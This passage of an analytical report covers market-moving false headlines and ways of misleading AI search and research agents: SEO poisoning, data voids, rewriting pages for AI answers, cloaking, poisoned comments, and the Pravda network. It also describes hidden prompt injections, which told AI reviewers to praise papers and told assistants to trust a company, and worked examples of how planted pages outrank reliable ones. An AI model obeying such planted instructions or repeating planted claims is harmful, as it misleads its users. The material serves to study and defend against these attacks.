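A smaller scare came ten years later, on May 22, 2023, when images of smoke beside the Pentagon circulated on Twitter. One came from an account that resembled a Bloomberg news feed and had a paid verification badge. The images were probably AI-generated. Fortune reported the next day that markets had dipped briefly until the Pentagon confirmed there had been no explosion, and that nobody knew who had made the images or why.

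### The tariff pause, 2025

On the morning of April 7, 2025, after US share prices had fallen for days, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. Hassett said the president would decide, and neither confirmed nor ruled out a pause. Less than two hours later, a headline claimed Hassett had said Trump was considering one. The following sequence comes from Czopek (2025), *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, and NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*.

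| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:30 am | Hassett answers the question on Fox News |
| 10:09 | Share prices begin to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with roughly 700 followers, posts the false headline |
| 10:12 | Another X account that covers markets posts it; traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous X account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats it |
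| About 10:14 | CNBC presenters mention it while trying to explain the rally, and the channel soon puts it in an on-screen banner; the website ForexLive warns that its source is unclear |
| Soon afterwards | Reuters publishes the claim, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary has called it "fake news" |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies it |

The value of US shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to NPR. Reuters withdrew its story, and CNBC said it had aired unconfirmed information.

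Prices were already rising at 10:09, so neither Walter Bloomberg's post nor Hammer Capital's can have started the rally. Early reports such as *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025), published about two hours after the rally, wrongly said the episode began with Walter Bloomberg's post. Later accounts found that Hammer Capital had posted two minutes earlier.

Hammer Capital later wrote that trading desks had begun sending out the headline at 10:09, but would not say which ones. Walter Bloomberg's owner gave the Wall Street Journal the same time for first seeing the headline. Both had an obvious reason to blame others, but the timing of the price rise does not depend on their accounts. The simplest explanation is that a distorted version of Hassett's answer circulated privately among traders before anyone posted it on X, and that the posts then brought in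 many more buyers. Prices may also have risen for some other reason, with the rumour being only a convenient explanation. Two minutes of rising prices in such a volatile market are not strong evidence for either explanation.

Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day delay to some tariffs for every country except China. The headline could have been based on a leak, but it could also have been a lucky guess, since the Fox News host had asked about a pause of exactly that length. Czopek found no credible report that the administration had publicly considered one before April 7. Without knowing who wrote the headline, nobody can say whether its author invented it to move prices, misheard Hassett or passed on true information too early.

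According to the Wall Street Journal, cited by Czopek, the people running the Walter Bloomberg account found the 10:12 post and decided that the headline must be credible "given the market movement". A minute later CNBC was using the same headline to explain the market movement, and then Reuters cited CNBC. A reader who saw the claim from all three might have counted three sources, although none of them had its own source for it.

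Market Index's *How a false X post triggered a brief trillion dollar rally* suggests that funds' headline-scanning algorithms and a shortage of sellers probably enlarged the rally. That is plausible, but the article is commentary and does not analyze who traded. Public evidence of trading programs' role is weaker here than for 2013, when Hunsader at least had timings.

### The energy secretary's post, 2026

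On March 10, 2026, during the war with Iran, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote on X that the Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the Strait of Hormuz. The war had cut oil shipments through the strait from about 20 million barrels a day to an estimated 1.6 million. Traders who had bet on a long closure rushed to close their positions. The price of US crude fell by as much as 19 percent, and an investment fund tied to oil futures lost $84 million of its market value in ten minutes, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*. The post then disappeared, and the White House confirmed that no escort had taken place. A spokesperson for the Department of Energy blamed an "incorrectly captioned" video clip.

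The 19 percent fall probably overstates the effect of the post. Oil had reached $119 the day before, then dropped nearly $34 within hours after Trump told CBS the war was close to complete. Officials kept making contradictory statements about the war, and no study like the one on United has estimated what the price would have been without Wright's post. The fund's ten-minute loss is better evidence of the post's effect because it covers a shorter time.

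The post came from Wright's own account, not from an impersonator or an intermediary who had garbled his words, and it concerned a subject an energy secretary should know well. A monitor that checked only who had published it would have accepted it. Checking the claim against other evidence would also have been hard, because most of the oil still passing through the strait was on ships that had switched off their tracking transponders.

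### Speed, relays and false confirmation

In both 2008 and 2013, prices hit bottom before most people could have checked the story. The low came about two minutes after the Associated Press post in 2013 and seven minutes after the newsletter's item appeared on Bloomberg in 2008. United's denial reached the terminals about 13 minutes after that item, and the White House's denial of the tariff pause came 22 minutes after the first known post. A trader who always waited for an official answer would avoid acting on false reports like these but would act late on true ones. Competition therefore pushes traders, and the people who program their software, to act before checking.

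The United article was searchable on Google News for a day and a half, but the share price moved only after a newsletter employee copied it to a service that professional traders watch. The employee's task was to search the web for recent bankruptcies, summarise the results and send the summary to subscribers. A language model with web search can now do all of that without a person. Anyone who wants to plant a story may therefore have more ways to get it relayed than in 2008, and fewer people may be in a position to notice a detail like the 97-cent share price.

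Price movements are an unreliable way to confirm a headline. In 2013 some programs did not trade partly because the wider market had not yet moved when they checked it. In 2025 the people behind Walter Bloomberg checked after the market had risen and took the rise as a reason to believe the headline. The same check can expose a false report in its first seconds but make it look true two minutes later, once other traders have acted on it.

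These price movements don't measure how easily a language model can be misled. No account of the four episodes identifies a language model that read the false report and traded on it. The programs that journalists described in 2013 matched keywords or added up word scores. A language model might have detected the old share price in the United article, or it might have produced the same one-line summary that the newsletter's employee wrote.

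Even among human traders, the size of a price fall does not measure how many believed the report. Marshall and colleagues cite an argument by the economist LeRoy that a trader who knows a rumour is false can still rationally sell, because others will believe it and push the price down. The 76 percent fall in United's shares therefore reflects selling by people who were fooled, by people who expected others to be fooled, and perhaps by programs that reacted only to the price.

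These episodes cannot show how often an attacker would succeed. Journalists investigated them because prices moved, and nobody counts the false headlines that traders ignored. Prices had also been swinging sharply before the 2025 and 2026 episodes, which may have made the reactions larger.

These cases also provide little evidence about an attacker who can only publish. The false reports of 2008, 2013 and 2026 reached traders through a Bloomberg terminal, a major news agency's account and a cabinet secretary's account. Hammer Capital, with about 700 followers, comes closest to an ordinary member of the public, but prices had begun to rise two minutes before it posted.

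## Manipulating what crawlers collect and search engines rank

Anyone can publish a web page and try to get a search engine to rank it highly, even without access to a Bloomberg terminal or a well-known account. This is usually slower, but most automated monitors depend on search.

### How a search engine finds and ranks a page

A crawler starts with a list of addresses it already knows, copies those pages, and adds the links it finds to the list. It returns most often to pages that change often. Google's crawler found the new link to the old United Airlines article 19 minutes after its previous visit. Website owners can ask crawlers not to copy their pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news websites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation websites do. An archive built by an AI crawler may therefore lack some of the coverage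 that would contradict a planted page.

Keyword search ranks pages by the words they share with the question, and rare words count for more. A simple version gives each word this many points:

points = log₁₀(pages in the archive ÷ pages that contain the word)

Suppose a forecaster searches an archive of a million pages for "Eastmoor battery factory fire deliveries", where Eastmoor is the site of the invented fire. Only 100 pages mention Eastmoor, so that word is worth 4 points. "Battery", "factory" and "deliveries" each appear on 10,000 pages and are worth 2 points each, while "fire" appears on 100,000 and is worth 1. The planted article contains all five words and scores 11. The company's latest delivery report is a better source on deliveries, but it scores only 6 because it covers all the company's factories without naming Eastmoor or mentioning a fire.

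Meaning-based search uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Imagine only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns fires and one for how much it concerns battery deliveries. The search engine compares the question with each page using this formula:

similarity = (fire₁ × fire₂ + deliveries₁ × deliveries₂) ÷ (length₁ × length₂)

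A text's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The question and the planted article are both (1, 1), so their similarity is 1, the maximum. The delivery report, at (0, 1), and a fire service's safety bulletin, at (1, 0), each have a similarity of 0.71 to the question. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers without such clear labels, but a page about exactly what the user asked still tends to score higher than a page about half of it.

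Neither formula measures whether a page is true, so web search engines add signs of reputation, such as how many other sites link to the page. These signs work well for popular subjects, where thousands of established pages compete, but less well for a narrow question that only a few pages answer.

The language model that reads the search results can have the same weakness. Hal Triedman, a researcher at Cornell, said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that many AI research tools treat a text's similarity to the question as a sign of its accuracy. His colleague Tingwei Zhang said the tools give a random Reddit comment almost the same weight as a government website.

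### From malware to false answers

SEO poisoning means manipulating search rankings so that a harmful or false page appears near the top. Criminals used it to spread malware long before AI summaries existed. In 2021 the security company Sophos described Gootloader, an operation that added pages to hacked websites of legitimate businesses. For one narrow question about a property agreement, Google's top result was the website of a Canadian medical practice. Visitors saw what looked like a forum thread about their exact question, with a link to a file containing malware. The page had the reputation of a real business and closely matched the question.

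Gootloader worked only if victims clicked on a search result and opened a file, but an AI summary can pass on false information to someone who never visits the page. In August 2025 the Washington Post reported that a man looking for a cruise line's customer service number called one shown in Google's AI summary and reached a scammer.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes a short answer above the search results, showed users a claim that President Trump had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group that posts absurd claims hoping AI systems will repeat them. The group started in January and had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026).

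Search Assist's answer cited an article on a website called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes WKNA49 as an official news channel, while the database calls the WKNA49 article false. The article looked like news, so Search Assist could find the story without retrieving the original joke on Reddit.

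DuckDuckGo fixed the answer and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". The database dates the incident to June 25, 18 days after the supposed death, but none of these accounts gives the exact period when users saw the claim or names another AI system that repeated it. Reddit left the group alone because it considers the posts obvious satire. That may be a reasonable rule for human readers, but Search Assist evidently failed to detect the satire.

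### Data voids and invented claims

A data void is a subject on which so little reliable material exists that planted pages dominate the search results. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018. The rabies story is an example, because no journalist had a reason to write that the president did not have rabies. Some researchers use data voids to explain chatbot errors about Russia.

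An invented name has a data void around it, which makes it convenient for public tests. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly linked to screen use. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (research papers not yet peer-reviewed). At least one of the preprints stated that the paper was entirely made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were treating the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

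In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that a chatbot given only the symptoms first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled those out. Real medical literature therefore gave some protection when the question was about sore eyes, but no such literature existed on bixonimania. A peer-reviewed article later cited the condition, and she believes this citation made it more credible to the chatbots. Neither magazine reports when each chatbot stopped repeating the claim.

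She designed the experiment to show how text enters a model's training data. But the condition appeared in the chatbots' answers within months, possibly weeks. A new model usually takes longer than that to train and release, so web search is the more likely explanation for at least some of the answers.

In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025), who works for the marketing software company Ahrefs, tested eight AI products using an invented luxury paperweight brand. He asked them 56 questions, published three conflicting false stories about the brand and an official page denying some of the claims, then asked the questions again. Five products (Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Mode) adopted the false stories. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted information in 37 to 39 percent of their answers. The two versions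 of ChatGPT did so in less than 7 percent and usually cited the official page. Claude's answers consistently and correctly stated that the brand did not exist, but never used any of the pages.

Search Engine Journal disputed that the experiment was about truth and lies. The objection has merit because the company on the "official" page was as fictional as the stories, so there was no true account for the products to repeat. Many of the questions also assumed something false, such as a celebrity endorsement. The test does show that some products repeat detailed claims from a single unverified page, but not how long they continue to do so, because Makosiewicz asked the questions only once after publishing the stories.

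*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a later test in which researchers wrote about a made-up concept on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect. Successes with invented names are therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could change an answer about a well-covered company or election.

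False claims about real events can also benefit from a data void until someone checks them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving the wrong answer. A chatbot can also flag a dubious source on its own. Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

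### Writing pages for AI answers

Generative engine optimisation means writing and placing pages so that AI answers cite or repeat them. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues coined the term in *GEO* (2023). They took the top five Google results for each of 1,000 test questions and had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in nine ways. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then answered the question from the five pages. The researchers measured a page's visibility by the share of the answer's words in sentences that cited it, giving more weight to sentences near the beginning.

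An unchanged page scored 19.3 out of 100. Adding quotations raised the score by 41 percent, to 27.2, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Repeating the question's keywords, an old trick for ranking higher in search engines, lowered the score to 17.7. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the visibility of the fifth-ranked page rose by 115 percent and that of the top page fell by 30 percent. They welcomed this as an opportunity for small businesses, but it equally helps anyone whose planted page has only just reached the top five.

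That experiment began with pages that Google already ranked highly, so it did not test whether rewriting helps a search engine find a page. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did not test this either, although its pages were live on the internet. For each of 80 fictional brands, the researchers published six descriptions of the same product, one original and five rewritten by different methods. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses and asked for a ranking. Descriptions rewritten with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a text according to how a model ranks it, came first for 66 to 76 percent of brands, compared with the 17 percent expected by chance. No other method came first for more than about 20 percent, including adding statistics, which was one of the best methods in 2023.

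CORE had an advantage on ChatGPT because its final revisions had used ChatGPT's rankings. CORE came first for 74 percent of brands when ChatGPT received the addresses in one order and for 94 percent when the order was reversed. Claude, which read the descriptions as plain text without web access, put CORE last on average. A page tuned for one system may therefore fail on another, and someone who wants to mislead an unknown monitor cannot easily tell which system to tune it for.

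### What AI search cites

A planted page doesn't always have to reach the first page of Google's results to be cited by an AI system. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and recorded the AI summaries Google placed above the results. Nearly 30 percent of the websites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that fewer than half of the links in Google's summaries were among the top ten results, and fewer than 60 percent were among the top hundred. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared answers to 1,000 requests for rankings of products and services and found that the sources cited by four AI systems also overlapped little with Google's top ten.

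Although the summaries drew on a wider choice of sources, Xu and colleagues found that the websites they cited were more credible on average than those on the first page of results. An earlier study found the opposite, but its broad categories could put a careful newspaper and a partisan one in the same class. Wikipedia was the most cited website in Google's ordinary results, its AI summaries and OpenAI's search tool, according to *Answer Bubbles* (2026).

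The phrasing of a search also affects whether Google shows an AI summary. Xu and colleagues found that summaries appeared for 65 percent of searches phrased as questions, compared with 10 percent of others. A page written to answer one exact question is therefore aimed at the kind of search most likely to produce a summary.

New websites have the best chance of joining the many sites that AI systems cite only occasionally. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The systems cited a small group of websites repeatedly and a very long list of others rarely. Detection software classed about 16 percent of the cited pages as AI-generated, which suggests that AI authorship alone does not prevent a page from being cited. This figure does not measure planted content, since AI-written pages can be accurate and people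 can write hoaxes.

A false answer is also weak evidence of a planted page, because a summary can misreport a reliable page. Xu and colleagues split the summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11 percent of them. Better sources did little to reduce these errors.

### Comments on pages that already rank

On websites where anyone can post, an attacker can add text to a page that search engines already rank highly. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI agents that run many searches and write a long report. They asked 176 questions in 11 subject areas. Of the pages that three openly available agents retrieved, 17 to 23 percent had user-generated content, such as Reddit threads, and the agents retrieved the same few pages repeatedly. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for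 all 11 questions in a group about product comparisons. One comment on the right page could therefore affect the answers to many questions, so an attacker doesn't need to guess a user's exact question.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated such comments by altering the search results before they reached the agent, without posting anything online. With as few as 13 words added to one page's search snippet, the altered text reached the agent in 57 to 76 percent of runs, depending on the system. When it did, 38 to 51 percent of the reports mentioned the promoted product or business. In a separate simulation with 460 questions about health supplements, altering one page led the agents to recommend a made-up compound 10 percent of the time.

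These figures apply only if the comment stays up. A moderator might delete it within an hour, and a search snippet might never include it. But Tingwei Zhang pointed out that moderators can hardly ban people from recommending a restaurant. Reddit told AdNews that its systems block 23 million views of spam a day and had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Reddit's figures are little help in estimating how often planted comments survive, because they don't include the number of fake posts that remain.

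### Where marketing becomes deception

Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective. The techniques overlap, but a company that publishes accurate test results under its own name deceives nobody, even if it formats them for a chatbot. The practice becomes deceptive when the company invents the results or hides that it published them.

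Optimisation can produce false claims even when nobody asks for them. Kong and colleagues used software to compare the numbers in the rewritten product descriptions with the products' actual specifications. It flagged 86 of 400 descriptions, including all 80 written by the method that adds statistics. That method prompts a language model to add figures, and the model may make them up if it has none to use. A shop owner who published such a page without checking it would spread false information, perhaps unknowingly.

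Hidden authorship is harder to detect, and AI search gives companies a reason to hide theirs. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which AI search engines preferred independent websites to brands' own pages, so praise from an apparent customer helps a company more than the same praise on its own site. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit group about supplements and experimental drugs, complained that companies were using the group to influence AI answers. The moderators banned discussion of peptides, which are heavily marketed, but this also stopped members from asking honest questions about them. One moderator believed that an app's makers had posed as an ordinary user asking for health advice, used bots to add comments, and later inserted a link to the app.

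Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* argues that the term "generative engine optimization" hides the damage such efforts can do. This criticism is fair when governments or companies conceal their role, but the term also covers clear writing and properly labelled tables. Search companies may have to take more responsibility for the results. 404 Media reported that a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for the content of its AI summaries.

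### Pages that show machines something else

A website can often tell which program is requesting a page and send different text to different programs. Many sites do this for harmless reasons, such as sending a smaller page to a phone. Cloaking means showing a search engine different content from what people see in order to mislead the search engine or its users. Gootloader similarly showed its fake forum only to visitors who met certain conditions and showed everyone else a harmless page. Google's spam rules forbid cloaking, and a site that breaks them can drop in the rankings or disappear from the results.

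Cloaking is a particular problem for AI answers because checking the cited source does not expose it. A user who opens the page sees the harmless version and may conclude that the AI system made a mistake. In October 2025 the security company SPLX showed that the method can work, using its own test pages, which gave AI tools a different account from the one human visitors saw. The test did not establish that anyone was using cloaking against the public.

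Hidden instructions, a form of indirect prompt injection, are used in practice. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found them in 17 research manuscripts online, with lead authors from 14 institutions. The instructions told AI systems to review the papers favourably, so they targeted reviewers who let a chatbot do their reviewing.

Businesses have tried something similar. In February 2026 Microsoft reported more than 50 concealed instructions from 31 companies, mostly behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one also asked the user's AI assistant, without the user's knowledge, to remember the company as a trustworthy source. Microsoft said it had added protections to its Copilot assistant. Neither Nikkei's count nor Microsoft's measures how often the instructions worked, but in both cases ordinary researchers and businesses planted them, rather than criminal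 gangs.

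## The Pravda network and its measured effect on chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of websites that automatically copy pro-Russian news and republish it in dozens of languages. It has no connection with the newspaper Pravda or the website Pravda.ru. Few people visit the sites, and several research groups believe they are really intended for AI systems. Since 2025, researchers have asked chatbots thousands of questions about Russian claims and reported that between 5 and 71 percent of the answers repeated them. Most of this variation is due to differences in the questions asked and in what the researchers counted as repeating a claim.

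### From town news to war propaganda

The network grew out of local news sites. According to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), the web developer Yevgeny Shevchenko helped create a Crimean news aggregator in 2011 and started the web agency TigerWeb in 2013. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, linked the agency to the news sites because they shared internet addresses and an advertising account.

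VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) lists 193 sites that the agency found between September and December 2023. Of these, 147 covered Russian and Ukrainian towns, and the oldest dated from 2013. They mostly carried harmless content, such as sports and festivals. Another 41 sites, created between April and December 2022, aimed war news at Russian speakers in Ukraine. The other five, which had "pravda" in their names, opened in June 2023 for readers in western countries that supported Ukraine.

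The sites only republish Telegram posts, articles from Russian news agencies and notices from local officials. Software translates them, sometimes badly. One French article called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". From June 23 to September 19, 2023, the five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles, or about 1,700 a day.

Later totals differ because researchers counted different things. In 2024 the operators began moving the sites to subdomains of a single address, with prefixes such as "nato" and "macron". By early 2025 DFRLab had found 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), published on February 26 by the US nonprofit American Sunlight Project, reported 182 domains and subdomains but only 97 distinct sites, because many of the addresses led to the same place. NewsGuard's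 *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported a total of 150 in March. That total included about 40 Russian-language sites for Ukrainian towns, which the American Sunlight Project treated as a separate network.

The most quoted figure, 3.6 million articles a year, is an extrapolation from ten sites. The American Sunlight Project picked them at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in January or February 2025. Together they published 2,134 articles, an average of 213.4 per site. A year has 182.5 periods of 48 hours, so the calculation is:

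213.4 articles × 97 sites × 182.5 periods ≈ 3.8 million articles a year

The American Sunlight Project rounded down to "more than 3.6 million". One Serbian-language site had published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the same method gives about 2 million. But the sample also left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined. The true figure could therefore be well above or below 3.6 million. NewsGuard presented the estimate as the number of articles published in 2024, although the sample came from a few weeks in early 2025. The estimate also counts every copy and translation of an article separately.

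### Are machines the intended readers?

In the same report, the American Sunlight Project coined the term LLM grooming for mass publication intended to make language models repeat a political line, through training data or retrieval. The argument that the Pravda network does this starts from how little its operators seem to care about human readers. The US site received 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, pictures overlapped, and scrolling sometimes failed. By contrast, Russia's state broadcaster RT runs a well-designed website with an estimated 14.4 million visits a month.

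Some people in Russian propaganda circles have had the idea of influencing AI systems. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard, which quoted him, did not report that he helped run the Pravda network. DFRLab nevertheless judges in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of some language models.

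The network's history makes this less certain. The American Sunlight Project dates the network to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, and treats the timing as evidence. But that is only when somebody registered the first of the five Pravda addresses. TigerWeb's sites had been collecting other people's news since 2014, so the publishing method predates ChatGPT by years.

The low traffic is also weaker evidence than it looks. The US site was less than two months old in December 2024. The five original Pravda sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. That audience is small, but it may be enough when the articles cost almost nothing.

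New sites also tended to appear around political events. The US address went live the day before the 2024 presidential election, and one for Syria followed soon after the fall of Bashar al-Assad. This timing makes sense for reaching people, or chatbots that search the web, while an event is in the news, but little sense for influencing models that have yet to be trained.

Human editors may be another audience. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles cite the network's pages, as do Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. These links can recirculate EU-banned material from the state outlets RT and Sputnik. The American Sunlight Project suggests two motives besides LLM grooming: to saturate the web so that more people see the material, and to make claims more believable by repeating them in many places.

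Another possibility is that the operators publish so much to impress whoever pays them. Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, as Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. There is no direct evidence that this happened here, but it would explain the high output and few readers just as well.

The case that the operators built the network for AI systems is weak, though by 2025 they may well have had such systems in mind. A chatbot can retrieve a page even if nobody wrote it for chatbots, so the operators' intentions are a poor guide to the network's effect. VIGINUM's search tests are more informative. In 2023 the French site was not among Google's first results for "France Ukraine", but it ranked first for "leader palestine syndicate", a combination of words that few other pages would have matched.

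### NewsGuard's audit

In early 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots: ChatGPT-4o, You.com's Smart Assistant, Grok, Pi, Le Chat, Copilot, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It used 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. One was that President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, in Ukraine. The app had never been available there.

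Each chatbot received three prompts about each story, for a total of 450 answers. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the story. The "leading" prompt was a request for details, worded as if the story were true. The "malign" prompt was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, and sometimes included instructions for getting around its safeguards.

The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55 percent of the answers (151), debunked it in 48.22 percent (217) and did neither in 18.22 percent (82). Seven of the ten chatbots linked to the network, citing 92 different articles across 56 answers. When NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, six of the ten presented the ban as fact. Some answers debunked a story but still linked to it. For example, one chatbot correctly said there was no evidence that Trump had ordered a US base in Greece to close, but listed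 three Pravda articles among its sources.

NewsGuard concluded that the network had "infected" western AI tools, but the audit does not establish where the chatbots got the stories. Only 56 answers linked to the network, so at least 95 of the 151 that repeated a false story did not. Two of the ten chatbots never show their sources, so some of these answers may have drawn on the network without linking to it. But they could equally have drawn on other sites, because everything the network publishes comes from somewhere else. NewsGuard acknowledges that a chatbot that blocked every Pravda site could still pick up the same claims from the original sources.

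In an earlier NewsGuard audit, conducted in mid-2024, ten leading chatbots repeated false stories created by Dougan 32 percent of the time. Those stories came from a different operation, although the Pravda network republished some of them. Because the two rates are so close, the 33 percent found for the Pravda network may reflect how chatbots handled NewsGuard's prompts about Russian falsehoods in general, rather than the network's influence.

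### The Harvard Kennedy School study

Alyukov and colleagues tested NewsGuard's conclusion in a study published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. On April 22, 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces. They ran each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report. Three concerned well-known false claims that major media had debunked. The other five closely matched very specific claims in Pravda articles, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

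21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) linked to the Pravda network. Four of those 34 used the link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source, but about a third treated the Pravda article as one side of "conflicting reports".

Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported the network's claims, while almost all the links to the network came from Copilot. Whether a chatbot cites Pravda evidently doesn't determine whether it gets a Russian claim wrong.

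The five specific prompts produced 20 of the links and NewsGuard's prompts produced 14, but the three prompts about well-known claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, its pages should have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts. They appeared only where mainstream coverage was thin, which suggests that the chatbots had run into data voids.

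This reading is reasonable, but the study is small. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict on a claim each time, so the 416 answers contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would. Only three prompts were about well-known claims, so the absence of links in those answers could also be partly luck. Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary and accept that some of the false answers may have been ordinary hallucinations.

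### Why the two results differ

Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. NewsGuard counted a false claim repeated "only with a caveat urging caution" as misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. If a chatbot said that Zelensky had reportedly banned Truth Social but that users should treat the report with caution, only NewsGuard would count that answer.

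The wording of the prompts also affects the results. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the false story or tried to elicit it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent of answers to biased ones and 24 percent of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. These figures measure how often the chatbots cited such sources, not how often they agreed with them, but they suggest that demanding pro-Russian evidence can roughly double the citation rate.

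The obscurity of NewsGuard's stories cannot explain the whole gap. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's prompts, which produced 160 of their answers. Even if all 21 supporting answers had come from those prompts, the rate for them would have been 13 percent, far below NewsGuard's 33 percent.

Language probably explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions in English, as NewsGuard did in its published examples, and Maristany de las Casas found only small differences between languages. Web search could matter more, because a chatbot without it cannot have read recent Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues chose chatbots connected to search engines, whereas NewsGuard tested a more mixed group, but neither study compared the same chatbot with search on and off.

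The timing may also have affected the results. NewsGuard published its audit on March 6, 2025, nearly seven weeks before the second study. AI companies had time to block some of the sites, and articles about the audit had put reliable corrections of several false stories online, which may have helped fill the data voids the audit had exposed.

In NewsGuard's defence, people do ask leading questions, and someone who has just read an obscure rumour may well ask a chatbot about it. A Pravda link in a list of sources can also lend the network credibility even when the answer is correct, a risk that Alyukov and colleagues recognise. Their best reply is that problems arise only when a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards also fail. A rate measured on questions chosen to meet those conditions is weak evidence of what most users see.

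The two explanations also overlap. A data void explains why a search engine picks a Pravda page, and LLM grooming is one possible reason the page exists. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that a false story repeated across enough fringe websites can exploit a void, because AI systems then summarise those websites. Alyukov and colleagues respond that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not western media have covered the subject, and that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. This is a good argument about what the operators intend, but it does not rule out an effect, because a network that republishes everything will cover obscure topics without targeting them.

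The explanations differ on what would happen if the network disappeared. If Pravda pages are changing the answers, the errors should become less common. If the main problem is a lack of good sources, chatbots would find the same claims on another unreliable website.

### Later audits

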